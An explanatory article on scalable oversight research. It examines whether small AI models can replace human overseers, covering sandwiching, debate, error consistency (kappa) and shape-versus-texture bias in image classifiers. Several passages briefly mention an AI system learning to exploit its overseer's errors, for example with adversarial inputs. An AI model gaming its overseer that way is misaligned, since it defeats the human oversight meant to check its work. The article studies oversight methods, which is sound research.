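# Do small AI models make the same mistakes as humans?

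## Why small models replace human overseers, and what counts as the same mistake

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Most of its working methods rely on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, people compare several answers to the same request. A second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers that this model scores highly. The people who compare, label or approve a system's output are its overseers, and the method works as long as they can tell a good answer from a bad one.

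To study what happens when humans can no longer oversee AI, researchers need overseers who find the task too hard. They could recruit people, but very often they use a small AI model instead. An overseer who never erred would leave nothing to study, so for the swap to be sound, the small model has to make the mistakes a human would. It is far from obvious that it does.

### Overseeing a more capable system

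*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Its human supervisors could not tell whether the code follows their instructions, or even whether it is safe to run. Milder cases already exist. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects studies in which users took fluent prose, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers assumed code was correct once it passed its unit tests, the small automatic checks programmers attach to their work.

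Scalable oversight refers to methods that help a weaker overseer judge the work of a more capable AI system. Amodei and colleagues defined the problem in 2016 as how to make the most of limited human oversight, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recalls. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses instead on supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". The methods remain largely experimental, and as of October 2026 *Comprehension Audits* had found no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

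Human oversight of AI systems that outperform people is hard to study experimentally. When the field took shape, no AI system outperformed people at every task, so researchers could not test that situation directly. And where a system does outperform every available person, nobody can check whether the overseer judged correctly.

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed a method called sandwiching to get around both obstacles. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group then tries to get expert-quality work out of the model without the experts' help. In one of Cotra's examples, expert software engineers train a model to solve short coding puzzles, and people who cannot code then try to match the result with their own procedure. In another, people fluent in only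 one of two languages try to train a translation model as good as one that bilinguals trained.

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, turned this into a protocol with three parties. The non-experts understand the task and act in good faith, but lack some of the knowledge or skill it requires. The model has most of that knowledge and skill but doesn't reliably use it. The experts take no part until the non-experts are convinced that they have succeeded, and then examine the result. If the result is poor, the researchers revise the oversight method and start again. They want a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt with nobody to correct them, because everyone will be in that position when overseeing a system more capable than the best expert.

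Their own trial was simplified. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of school- to professional-level exam questions, and from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words, for which they had five minutes per question. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

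Each task had five participants, one of whom did far better unaided than the other four (84% against 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY). Bowman and colleagues left both high scorers out of the results because they also outscored the model, and sandwiching requires participants who are less capable than the model at the task. The human in such an experiment therefore has a chosen level of ability, and anyone who replaces that person with a model has to decide which person the model should resemble.

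### Why researchers put a model in the person's place

Bowman and colleagues used questions with known answers, so an answer key replaced the experts. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also used an answer key, but they replaced the non-experts too, with language models they describe as "stand-ins for human judges". They give lower cost and faster iteration as their reasons.

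Studies can be much larger when models replace human judges. Bowman and colleagues collected answers to 100 questions per task from ten people in all. Kenton and colleagues ran nine tasks of 128 questions each under several oversight methods, which took about 5 million calls to a model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of judge in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, and analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models.

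An experiment with human participants usually takes weeks to set up, and changing the method can mean running the participants again. Small models let researchers test many methods quickly. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment in which nine AI agents spent five days inventing and testing ways for a weaker model to train a stronger one. The researchers chose a pair of models small enough for each training run to finish in under two hours, and the agents could submit their attempts for automatic scoring as often as they liked. The experiment would hardly be possible with people as the weak supervisors.

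Another advantage of small models is that researchers can repeat a test under the same conditions. A person who has judged a question once cannot judge it afresh, because people remember, learn and get tired. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, advise experimenters to shuffle the order of items for each participant. People may make more mistakes towards the end of a session, and in a fixed order those mistakes would coincide simply because everyone saw the same items last. Researchers can reset a model, give it the same item again, or change one word of its instructions and keep everything else constant. This repeatability is useful, but it doesn't show that a model judges well. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an experiment in which two small judge models gave highly repeatable verdicts that correlated only weakly with those of a panel of human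 raters.

The last reason is that small models allow a wider choice of questions. Sandwiching with people requires questions that ordinary participants cannot answer but whose answers are beyond doubt, and good questions of that sort are scarce. With a small model, researchers can use any question with a known answer that the model gets wrong, including many that educated people find easy.

Many papers now treat human and small-model overseers as interchangeable. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes scalable oversight as the question of how "a weak human or model" can supervise a stronger system. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work by Wen and colleagues, says that the weak model "stands in for humans".

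Some of the researchers who popularized the practice were more cautious about it. Burns and colleagues, who had small models label the training data of larger ones, warn that today's weak models may make different errors from people supervising superhuman systems. They suggest checking whether the results are similar when third-graders supervise. Kenton and colleagues list the absence of human judges as a limitation of their study. Cotra's original proposal includes the rule "If you're not dealing with humans, it probably doesn't count", but Cotra was concerned with the choice of task, since one that needs no human feedback is probably too easy to specify.

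Using small models as stand-ins for human overseers also creates a problem unrelated to error patterns. If a weak and a strong model differ only in ability, the weak one scores best by handing every question to the strong one, which leaves the strong model without oversight. Debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, avoids this problem because one debater has to defend the wrong answer.

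### What "small" means

"Small" has at least three senses in this literature. It can refer to the number of parameters, which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts; a model with "7B" in its name has about 7 billion. It can refer to training compute, the total amount of calculation used in training. Burns and colleagues order their models this way, and their largest had about ten million times the compute of the smallest. "Small" can also loosely mean weak, or less capable than the model being supervised.

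A model's size and strength usually go together, but not always. The weaker judges in the experiments of Carro and colleagues include Gemma-3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, but also GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are not small. They count as weaker because they rank below the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, on public leaderboards. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests models that watch other AI agents at work and step in when something goes wrong. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which the paper describes as a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), shared the lead among five supervisors, at least 6 points ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. It also wrote more than eight times as much text per decision as GPT-6.1 Sol did. A small model with a lot of time to reason can evidently be a strong overseer, so descriptions of an experiment should include how much reasoning it allows as well as the model's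 size.

What counts as small also changes quickly. In 2021 Cotra advised researchers to start with a model of well over 1 billion parameters if they wanted one that might outdo people at something interesting. Five years later, Wen and colleagues ran an experiment in which Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, supervised the strong model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. They call both models small. A finding about "small models" therefore means little without the model's name, size and date. The most useful general definition is that a small model has few parameters, or little training compute, compared with the strongest models of its time.

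### Three questions about mistakes

The claim that a model makes human-like mistakes could mean any of three things: the model and the person fail on the same items, they give the same wrong answer when they fail, or an experiment leads to the same conclusion whether the model or the person takes part. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

If an exam question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the options are Canberra, Sydney, Auckland and Perth, a person who picks Sydney and a model that picks Auckland are both wrong, but they have not made the same mistake. Sydney is the distractor (the test designer's word for a wrong option) that tempts people, because it is the country's most famous city. The difference matters when an overseer's answers are used as training labels. A model can still learn the right pattern if the wrong labels are scattered over all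 the distractors, but if they are all Sydney, there is a consistent false pattern to learn. Many oversight experiments can't show this difference because they offer only two options. Kenton and colleagues, for instance, reduced every multiple-choice question to the correct answer and one wrong one, so any two judges who both failed a question had necessarily given the same answer.

Oversight experiments mostly compare methods, so a small model can make different mistakes from people without changing an experiment's conclusion. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, tests whether a weaker judge scores a stronger model's answers better after a debate than after hearing one side or seeing the answer alone. Replacing people with a small model does no harm if both rank those methods in the same order. But a model that makes the same mistakes as people when it answers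 alone may still respond differently to an argument. Carro and colleagues, for instance, found that debate made human judges more accurate but mostly did not do so for the weaker models.

*Judge AI* (2026) used language models to repeat some experiments that earlier researchers had run on federal judges and law students. In most respects the models decided the cases as the judges had, but sympathy for a party, which the law treats as irrelevant, affected only the judges' decisions. A researcher who used the models in place of judges to test whether sympathy affects verdicts would therefore have got the wrong answer. On this point the models resembled the law students, so whether models are good substitutes also depends on which people they are supposed to replace.

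### Why equal accuracy settles none of this

A small model can match a person's test score and still be a poor replacement, because the two may make different mistakes. If each gets 80 of 100 items right, their 20 errors may fall on the same 20 items or on 40 different ones. Even when they miss the same item, they may choose different wrong answers. Two overseers with equal accuracy can also lead to different experimental results. If one makes errors at random and the other errs on every question about medicine, a system that learns to exploit its overseer would find only the second easy to exploit.

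The obvious remedy is to compare item by item. Trial-level agreement is the share of items on which two decision makers are both right or both wrong. Taken alone it flatters accurate pairs. Two parties who are each right 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of items even if their errors have nothing to do with each other, because both are nearly always right. Geirhos and colleagues, working on human and machine vision, therefore borrowed a correction that psychologists and medical researchers use when they compare raters, Cohen's kappa:

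kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the trial-level agreement just described. Expected agreement is how often two independent decision makers with the same accuracies would agree by chance, which is the probability that both are right plus the probability that both are wrong. Geirhos and colleagues call the resulting kappa error consistency. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no higher than chance, 1 means the two are right and wrong on exactly the same items, and a negative value means each tends to be right where the other is wrong.

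Here is an invented example. On 100 items a person gets 80 right and a small model 70. Both are right on 62 items and both are wrong on 12, which fixes the rest of the table:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Observed agreement is (62 + 12) / 100 = 0.74. Expected agreement is the chance that both are right, 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56, plus the chance that both are wrong, 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, which gives 0.62. Kappa is (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.12 / 0.38, or about 0.32.

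Chance would produce most of the 74% agreement, but the model and the person share 12 errors, twice the 6 expected by chance. The model fails on 30% of all items but on 60% of the items that the person got wrong.

The natural benchmark for a human-model kappa, such as the 0.32 here, is the kappa between two people on the same items, because people do not agree perfectly with one another either. A kappa of 1 was impossible in this example because the two accuracies differ. The measure is designed to record only whether each answer is right or wrong, so the person who chose Sydney and the model that chose Auckland count as agreeing because both are wrong.

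### Shared errors without a shared mechanism

A model and a person can have a high kappa and still work through the items in different ways. Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors "a necessary, but not a sufficient condition" for similar strategies. They give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which use quite different procedures to sort a list but always produce the same output. If two parties' errors coincide no more often than expected by chance, however, they are probably not using the same strategy.

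A more ordinary reason for errors to coincide is that some items are hard for everybody. Suppose a person and a model each classify 100 photographs of cats and dogs, 20 of them too blurred to make out. Both get the 80 clear ones right and guess the rest at random, independently of each other. On average each scores 90, and they agree on 90 items: the 80 clear ones and half of the blurred ones. Expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. That is higher than in the example above, even though the two have nothing in common except that neither can make out a blurred photograph. In explaining their scale, Geirhos and colleagues describe a kappa above 0 as "similar strategies", which is too generous on this arithmetic.

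People also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, cites Knight and Leveson's classic finding that teams of programmers working independently still made correlated mistakes. In a model by Eckhardt and Lee, such correlations arise because some inputs are hard for everyone.

The reason a small model's errors coincide with a person's matters once the test items change. On a fixed test, the model can look like a good copy of the person just because the same items are hard for both. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points to adversarial perturbations, which are slight changes to an input calculated to mislead a classifier. These carry over from one model to another with near-total success, whereas they have a measurable effect on people only under severe time limits, and even then a far smaller one.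 Finding such inputs takes a search, and an AI system that learns to win its overseer's approval is running much the same kind of search.

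## Images whose shape and texture disagree

One way to test whether a model and a person rely on the same information is to show both an image whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with an elephant's skin. Their answers, "cat" or "elephant", show whether each relied more on shape or texture. With an ordinary photograph of a cat, a correct answer could rest on either, because the outline and the fur both indicate a cat.

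### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images in which shape and texture disagree. They started with 160 photographs of single objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, such as a close-up of elephant skin. For man-made things such as bottles and clocks, which have no skin or fur, the texture picture showed many objects of the same kind side by side. They then merged pairs of pictures using style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture in the surface patterns of another. It adjusts the pixels step by step until a neural network detects both the layout of the object photograph and the mix of local patterns in the texture picture.

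The shapes and textures came from 16 categories: five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six everyday objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). Each category's shape appeared with each category's texture in five images. The shape and texture came from the same category in 80 images and conflicted in the other 1,200.

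Ten people took the test. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise. The noise was meant to limit further processing in the brain, because the networks in the comparison process an image in a single pass. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture and told participants that there was no right or wrong answer.

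Four networks classified the same images. All were convolutional neural networks, which detect small patterns across an image and combine them layer by layer, and all had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The result for each person or network is its shape bias:

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

Shape bias excludes answers that name neither the shape nor the texture. Someone who names the shape on 900 images, the texture on 100 and something else on 200 therefore has a shape bias of 900 / 1,000, or 90%.

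People had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet (about 60 million parameters) had 42.9%, GoogLeNet (7 million) 31.2%, ResNet-50 (26 million) 22.1% and VGG-16 (138 million) 17.2%. Size doesn't explain that order. People and networks had both recognized nearly all the original photographs, so comparing accuracy on those would not have shown this difference.

People also find it hard to suppress their preference for shape. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told another ten people to ignore the shape and report the texture, but the participants' shape bias was still about 70%.

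### Training on stylized images

A network may favour texture because texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks called BagNets, which can only use small patches of an image. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs.

Stylized-ImageNet contains every ImageNet photograph repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that models can no longer use an object's texture as a shortcut to its label. The small-patch BagNet reached only 10% accuracy on these images. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on the original photographs. The model trained on stylized images was also more robust to most kinds of image distortion, but not to blur.

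Texture bias is avoidable in small networks. A researcher can give a small model a high shape bias by changing the training images.

### Larger models, longer training and language

Later models came closer to the human figure without such special images. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) trained a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into squares and lets information pass between any two of them. It had 22 billion parameters, while the largest comparable model had 4 billion. They report that it matched human shape and texture preferences better than any earlier model.

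Comparisons within model families don't support the idea that size produces a human-like shape bias. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, including Geirhos, ran the original cue-conflict images through dozens of models in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024). Some were versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Others were vision-language models, which connect an image encoder, often CLIP, to a language model so users can ask questions about a picture.

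| Family | Smaller model and its shape bias | Larger model and its shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, trained on ImageNet | ResNet-50 (26 million parameters): 23% | ResNet-152 (60 million): 29% |
| EVA-02-CLIP | E/14+ (5 billion): 62% | 8B (8 billion): 57% |
| LLaVA v1.5 | 7B: 61% | 13B: 64% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 7B: 59% | 34B: 56% |
| InternVL-Chat | 1.1 (13B language model): 68% | 1.2+ (34B language model): 61% |

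The differences are small and go in both directions. In the last two rows, the larger version also uses a different language model, so size is not the only thing that changes.

Training makes a bigger difference. One CLIP transformer, trained on image captions, had a shape bias of 60%, which dropped to 32% after further training on ImageNet labels, although its size stayed the same. A ResNet-50 trained on captions in the same way scored 21%, slightly below the ordinary ResNet-50, so the benefit of captions seems to depend on the architecture.

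Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of the training objective in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*. They kept the labelled images but also trained the image network to represent categories similarly when their descriptions are similar in a language model. This shifted the network's decisions from texture towards shape on conflict images the researchers made themselves.

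The length of training matters too. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, tested saved copies of one CLIP model from the start of training to the 65th pass through the data. Texture bias was strongest in the early passes and then declined. If "small" means trained with little compute, the early copies are the small models, and this is the best evidence in this literature that small models have a less human-like bias. The study doesn't test the effect of the amount of data, because the later copies had trained on the same data more times. None of these studies measures how shape bias changes when only the number of training images changes.

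The wording of the question also affects the shape bias of vision-language models. The models that Gavrikov and colleagues tested had shape biases between 48% and 74% when asked neutrally which option best describes the image. Changing the prompt moved the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49% and 72%, with little effect on accuracy. The larger InternVL-Chat was no easier to steer. How closely such a model matches people therefore depends partly on the prompt, but no prompt in the study brought a model near the human shape bias of 96%.

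### Answers and backgrounds that distort the score

The formula leaves out every answer that names neither the shape nor the texture. There can be many of these, and Geirhos and colleagues noted that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks. Leaving these answers out can change which model ranks higher. In the results of Gavrikov and colleagues, InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B has the highest shape bias of the vision-language models, 73.8%, but it names the shape or the texture on only 72.3% of images. InternVL-Chat 1.1 has a lower shape bias, 68.3%, but names one or the other on 89.3%. Multiplying each model's two figures shows that InternVL names the shape more often, on 61% of images compared with 53% for InstructBLIP.

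Defenders of the measure accept this point. The original paper plots the share of usable answers beside the shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues also report that share throughout, and they note that a model could reach a perfect shape bias by mislabelling every image it would otherwise have classified by texture. Quoting the shape bias without the share of usable answers can therefore mislead readers.

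A second criticism is that style transfer spreads elephant skin over the whole picture, not just the cat, so the texture takes up more of the image than the shape does. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) removed the texture outside the outline and retested 86 models, whose shape bias rose substantially. The increase for ordinary networks was about as large as the increase that stylized training had produced in their counterparts on the standard images.

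Geirhos and colleagues had tried something similar in one control, where they filled an object's silhouette with a conflicting texture and left the rest white. People still went by the outline, while the networks showed a weaker texture bias than they had on the original images. The original gap of more than 70 percentage points between people and ResNet-50 is therefore partly due to how the images were made.

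### Texture or local shape?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original interpretation altogether in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the texture pictures also contain pieces of shape. For example, a picture of many clocks contains clock outlines. They also suspect that the response screen may have nudged undecided participants towards shape, because its icons were silhouettes.

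Their own experiment removes one kind of information at a time, rather than making clues conflict, and measures how much accuracy remains. Twenty people and twelve networks classified photographs from the same 16 categories, and the people chose among written category names instead of icons. The experimenters filtered some photographs to smooth away fine texture but keep the edges. They cut others into a grid of tiles and shuffled them. Shuffling large tiles destroys the overall shape, and shuffling small ones also breaks up the parts. The table gives the percentage of their original accuracy that the people and networks kept.

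| | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 tiles shuffled | 6 × 6 tiles shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 97 | 76 |
| ResNet-50, basic training (26 million parameters) | 80 | 83 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, modern training (26 million) | 87 | 94 | 62 |
| MobileNetV3 (5 million) | 76 | 80 | 22 |
| CLIP transformer (87 million) | 95 | 96 | 76 |

Shuffling small tiles of an image preserves its texture, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have kept most of its accuracy. The basic ResNet-50 instead lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks like it rely on local shape, meaning the contours of parts such as an ear or a wheel.

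This is a good argument against the word "texture", but a weaker one against the comparison with people. Geirhos and colleagues had defined texture broadly enough to include small repeated shapes, and they contrasted local patterns with the shape of the whole object. Both papers conclude that the older networks rely on local information. The new figures also still show a difference between those networks and people, since smoothing the texture reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth and people's by 2%. Because the new experiment had no conflicting images, it can't show how much the icons influenced the original result.

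The table also shows that MobileNetV3, the smallest network in the study, lost the most under every alteration. But two versions of ResNet-50 with identical parameter counts kept 28% and 62% after the finer shuffling, so a better training recipe can help a lot without making the network larger. The CLIP transformer matched people most closely, and it is the same size as an ordinary vision transformer that kept only 64%.

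### Recognizing the whole arrangement

A network that classifies images by shape rather than texture may still not recognize the object as a whole. Doshi and colleagues tested this with visual anagrams. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Only the arrangement distinguishes the two animals. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. With nine animals to choose from, random guessing succeeds on about 1 pair in 81.

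The basic ResNet-50 solved 17% of the pairs, while the best models approached the human score. Again, training mattered more than size. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels solved 24%. SigLIP, which has the same design and size but was trained on images paired with text, solved 78%, although the two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet.

Shape bias predicted these scores only moderately. The correlation across the 86 models was 0.64, so shape bias accounts for about 41% of the variation. Networks trained on stylized images had much higher shape biases than their ordinary counterparts but hardly better anagram scores. Doshi and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image drove the decisions of a stylized ResNet-50, and found that these were often small fragments rather than the whole object. Stylized training evidently teaches a network to ignore misleading textures, whereas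 people both ignore them and take in the whole object.

Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025), in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, found a similar gap in much larger systems. They showed people and models a shape and asked which of three others matched it, when the matching shape had a different texture, background and orientation. People made almost no errors. The vision-language models, from 2024 and 2025, were right between 55% and 79% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. The models did better when the shape was a recognizable object such as a car. A small network trained specifically for the task solved it perfectly, so the large models' errors came from what they had learned, not from a lack of capacity.

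### What shape bias says about mistakes

The cue-conflict test is an odd way to look for human-like mistakes, because neither the shape nor the texture is a wrong answer. Only answers that name neither are clear mistakes, and the shape-bias formula excludes them. Shape bias measures a preference that can sometimes predict mistakes.

We can be fairly confident that a small model with a shape bias of 22% will often label a cat with an elephant's skin texture "elephant", where nearly every person says "cat". Such a model is therefore a bad substitute for people in any experiment where texture may mislead. The risk of using it is greatest when the images come from an AI system that learns to win its overseer's approval.

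A high shape-bias score justifies much less confidence. The model may have become better at recognizing shapes, or only worse at recognizing textures. Shape and texture agree in ordinary photographs, so the score also doesn't indicate which of those the model will get wrong. Only an image-by-image measure such as error consistency can show whether a higher shape bias tends to bring a model's errors closer to people's.

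A model that handles shape and texture as people do may still handle other cues quite differently. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested seven other pairs or triplets of conflicting cues and collected ten human answers for every image. When a picture combined the coarse, blurry content of one object with the fine detail of another, people chose the coarse object 79.5% of the time, while no model did so more than 61% of the time.

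Model size had a consistent effect in only one type of conflict, where the name of one object was written across a picture of another. People chose the pictured object in 67.5% of cases. Among the Qwen3.5 models, the figure rose from 29.4% with 0.8 billion parameters to 96.5% with 27 billion, and the InternVL3.5 family showed the same trend. The smallest Qwen model therefore chose the written word about twice as often as people did, and the largest almost never chose it.

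## Sixteen image classifiers compared with people, image by image

Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) and used it to check whether image classifiers fail on the same images as people. They tested sixteen networks trained on ImageNet, ranging in size from SqueezeNet (about 1.2 million parameters) to VGG-19 (144 million). The oldest was AlexNet, from 2012.

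Ordinary photographs leave few mistakes to compare, because people and networks both get about 96% of them right. The researchers kept one set of photographs as a baseline, with answers from two people. They took three sets of altered images, along with ten people's answers, from the 2018 texture study. One was the cue-conflict set, where only the shape now counted as the right answer. Another showed objects as line drawings, and the third showed them as black silhouettes.

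| Images | Images per person | People's average accuracy | Networks' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 1,280 | 78% | 12–27% |
| Line drawings | 160 | 87% | 14–38% |
| Silhouettes | 160 | 75% | 24–56% |

As in the texture study, people chose one of 16 categories. The networks had learned 1,000 narrower labels, including many dog breeds. For each category, the researchers averaged a network's probabilities over the matching labels, then took the category with the highest average as the network's answer.

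### Networks resembled one another more than they resembled people

On the cue-conflict images, the average kappa between two people was 0.331. It was only 0.068 between ResNet-50 (26 million parameters) and people, not far above chance. AlexNet, by then eight years old, scored slightly higher, at 0.080.

CORnet-S, a seventeenth network, scored 0.066. Its designers had modelled it on the primate visual system, with connections that feed signals back through the same layers. It led Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict primates' brain activity and behaviour. Yet it matched every participant less closely than any two participants matched each other. Its kappa with ResNet-50, which has no such feedback connections, was 0.711.

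On all three altered sets, the networks agreed with one another more than people did. The highest kappa that Geirhos and colleagues report, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have different designs and different numbers of layers (121 and 18) but were trained on the same images.

Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet did not reliably make more human-like errors. ImageNet accuracy explained almost none of the variation in kappa on the cue-conflict images and line drawings. It explained 25% on silhouettes, where the more accurate networks' errors were more human-like, and 21% on ordinary photographs, where their errors were less human-like. The photograph result deserves the least weight because it rests on two people who made few mistakes.

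An appendix examines whether a higher shape bias goes with more human-like errors. Among networks trained on different amounts of stylized images, kappa with people on the cue-conflict set rose from 0.068 at a shape bias of 21% to 0.098 at 35% and 0.195 at 81%. Shape-biased training seems to help, although the most shape-biased network was still well short of 0.331. But a network that goes by shape also gets more of these images right, and that alone can raise kappa.

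### How unequal accuracy limits kappa

Kappa subtracts the agreement that two accuracies would produce by chance, but the accuracies still limit how high it can go. Suppose again that a person gets 80 of 100 items right and a small model gets 70. They agree most if all of the model's 70 right answers are among the person's 80. Both are then right on 70 items and wrong on 20, and they differ on the other 10. Observed agreement is 0.90 and expected agreement is 0.62, as before, so the highest possible kappa is (0.90 − 0.62) / 0.38, or about 0.74.

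In general, observed agreement cannot exceed 1 minus the difference between the two accuracies. This is the highest kappa that models of different accuracy can reach with a person who is right 80% of the time:

| Model's accuracy | 20% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible kappa | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

The limit on kappa falls as the model's accuracy moves away from the person's in either direction, so a model can get a low kappa because it is much better or much worse than people. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that if either the model or the person makes no mistakes, kappa is 0 whatever the other does.

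On the cue-conflict images, the limit was much lower for ResNet-50 and a person than for two people. The network named the shape on 18% of the images and people did so on 78%, so its kappa with people could not have exceeded about 0.12. It reached 0.068, more than half of that. The participants differed less from one another in accuracy, and their published scores put the average limit for two people at about 0.77. Their kappa of 0.331 was only 43% of that limit, a smaller share than the network's.

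Klein and colleagues offer another way to correct for the limit besides dividing by the maximum. A model could copy a person's result, right or wrong, on some share of the items and be right or wrong independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, kappa equals the share copied. The kappa of 0.331 between two people therefore means that they behave roughly as if one had copied the other's result on a third of the images.

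If the accuracies differ, kappa is the copied share multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch:

kappa = copied share × (1 − p² − (1 − p)²) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here p is the person's accuracy. With accuracies of 80% and 70%, the factor is 0.32 / 0.38, or 0.84, so the kappa of 0.32 in the earlier example corresponds to copying 37.5% of the person's results. For ResNet-50 on the cue-conflict images, the factor is about 0.52, so a kappa of 0.068 corresponds to copying about 13%.

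By this measure the network is again less human-like than another person would be, though the gap is smaller than in the raw kappas. Two reasonable corrections thus give opposite answers, so the cue-conflict images are weak evidence on whether networks and people find the same images hard. They do clearly show that the networks rarely named the shape, as the texture study had already found.

The limit may also explain the silhouette result. The least accurate network got 24% right, so its kappa with a typical participant could not have exceeded about 0.19, while the most accurate got 56% right and could have reached 0.60. Kappa could therefore rise with accuracy even if the more accurate networks did not recognize silhouettes in a more human way.

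### Fifty-two models on seventeen kinds of image

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with people on 17 sets of images. Five sets were sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and stylized photographs. The other twelve were photographs altered in ways such as blurring, rotating, removing the colour or adding noise, mostly at several strengths. Four to ten people classified each set, giving 85,120 answers in all. The researchers calculated kappa separately at each strength, left out those at which people scored below 20%, and averaged the rest.

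A CLIP transformer matched people best, with an average kappa of 0.281. Its image network had about 88 million parameters, and it had learned from 400 million captioned images. AlexNet scored 0.165, and most networks trained on ImageNet alone scored between 0.17 and 0.22. People agreed with one another more, by roughly 0.2 in kappa.

Size had no consistent effect. Each row of this table compares two models with the same type of design and the same training data.

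| Family | Smaller model: kappa (accuracy) | Larger model: kappa (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| MNASNet | 2 million parameters: 0.173 (47%) | 4 million: 0.189 (52%) |
| DenseNet | 8 million: 0.200 (58%) | 20 million: 0.212 (62%) |
| ResNet | 12 million: 0.201 (52%) | 60 million: 0.190 (58%) |
| Vision transformer | 86 million: 0.223 (66%) | 304 million: 0.222 (71%) |
| BiT-M, 50 layers | 26 million: 0.240 (65%) | 217 million: 0.228 (68%) |
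| BiT-M, 101 layers | 45 million: 0.252 (67%) | 388 million: 0.204 (68%) |

The larger model is more accurate in every row, but its kappa is higher only in the first two, where both models are small. A later and much larger model, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, ranks first overall in the results table of bethgelab's *model-vs-human*, the public version of this benchmark, because its accuracy and uncorrected agreement are closest to people's. Its kappa is 0.258, lower than that of a CLIP model about 250 times smaller.

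Training data had a clearer effect. Geirhos and colleagues fitted a regression to the 52 models and found that those trained on more than ImageNet had higher kappas. Transformers also had somewhat higher kappas than convolutional networks. The regression did not include the number of parameters, and its predictors together explained about half of the variation in kappa.

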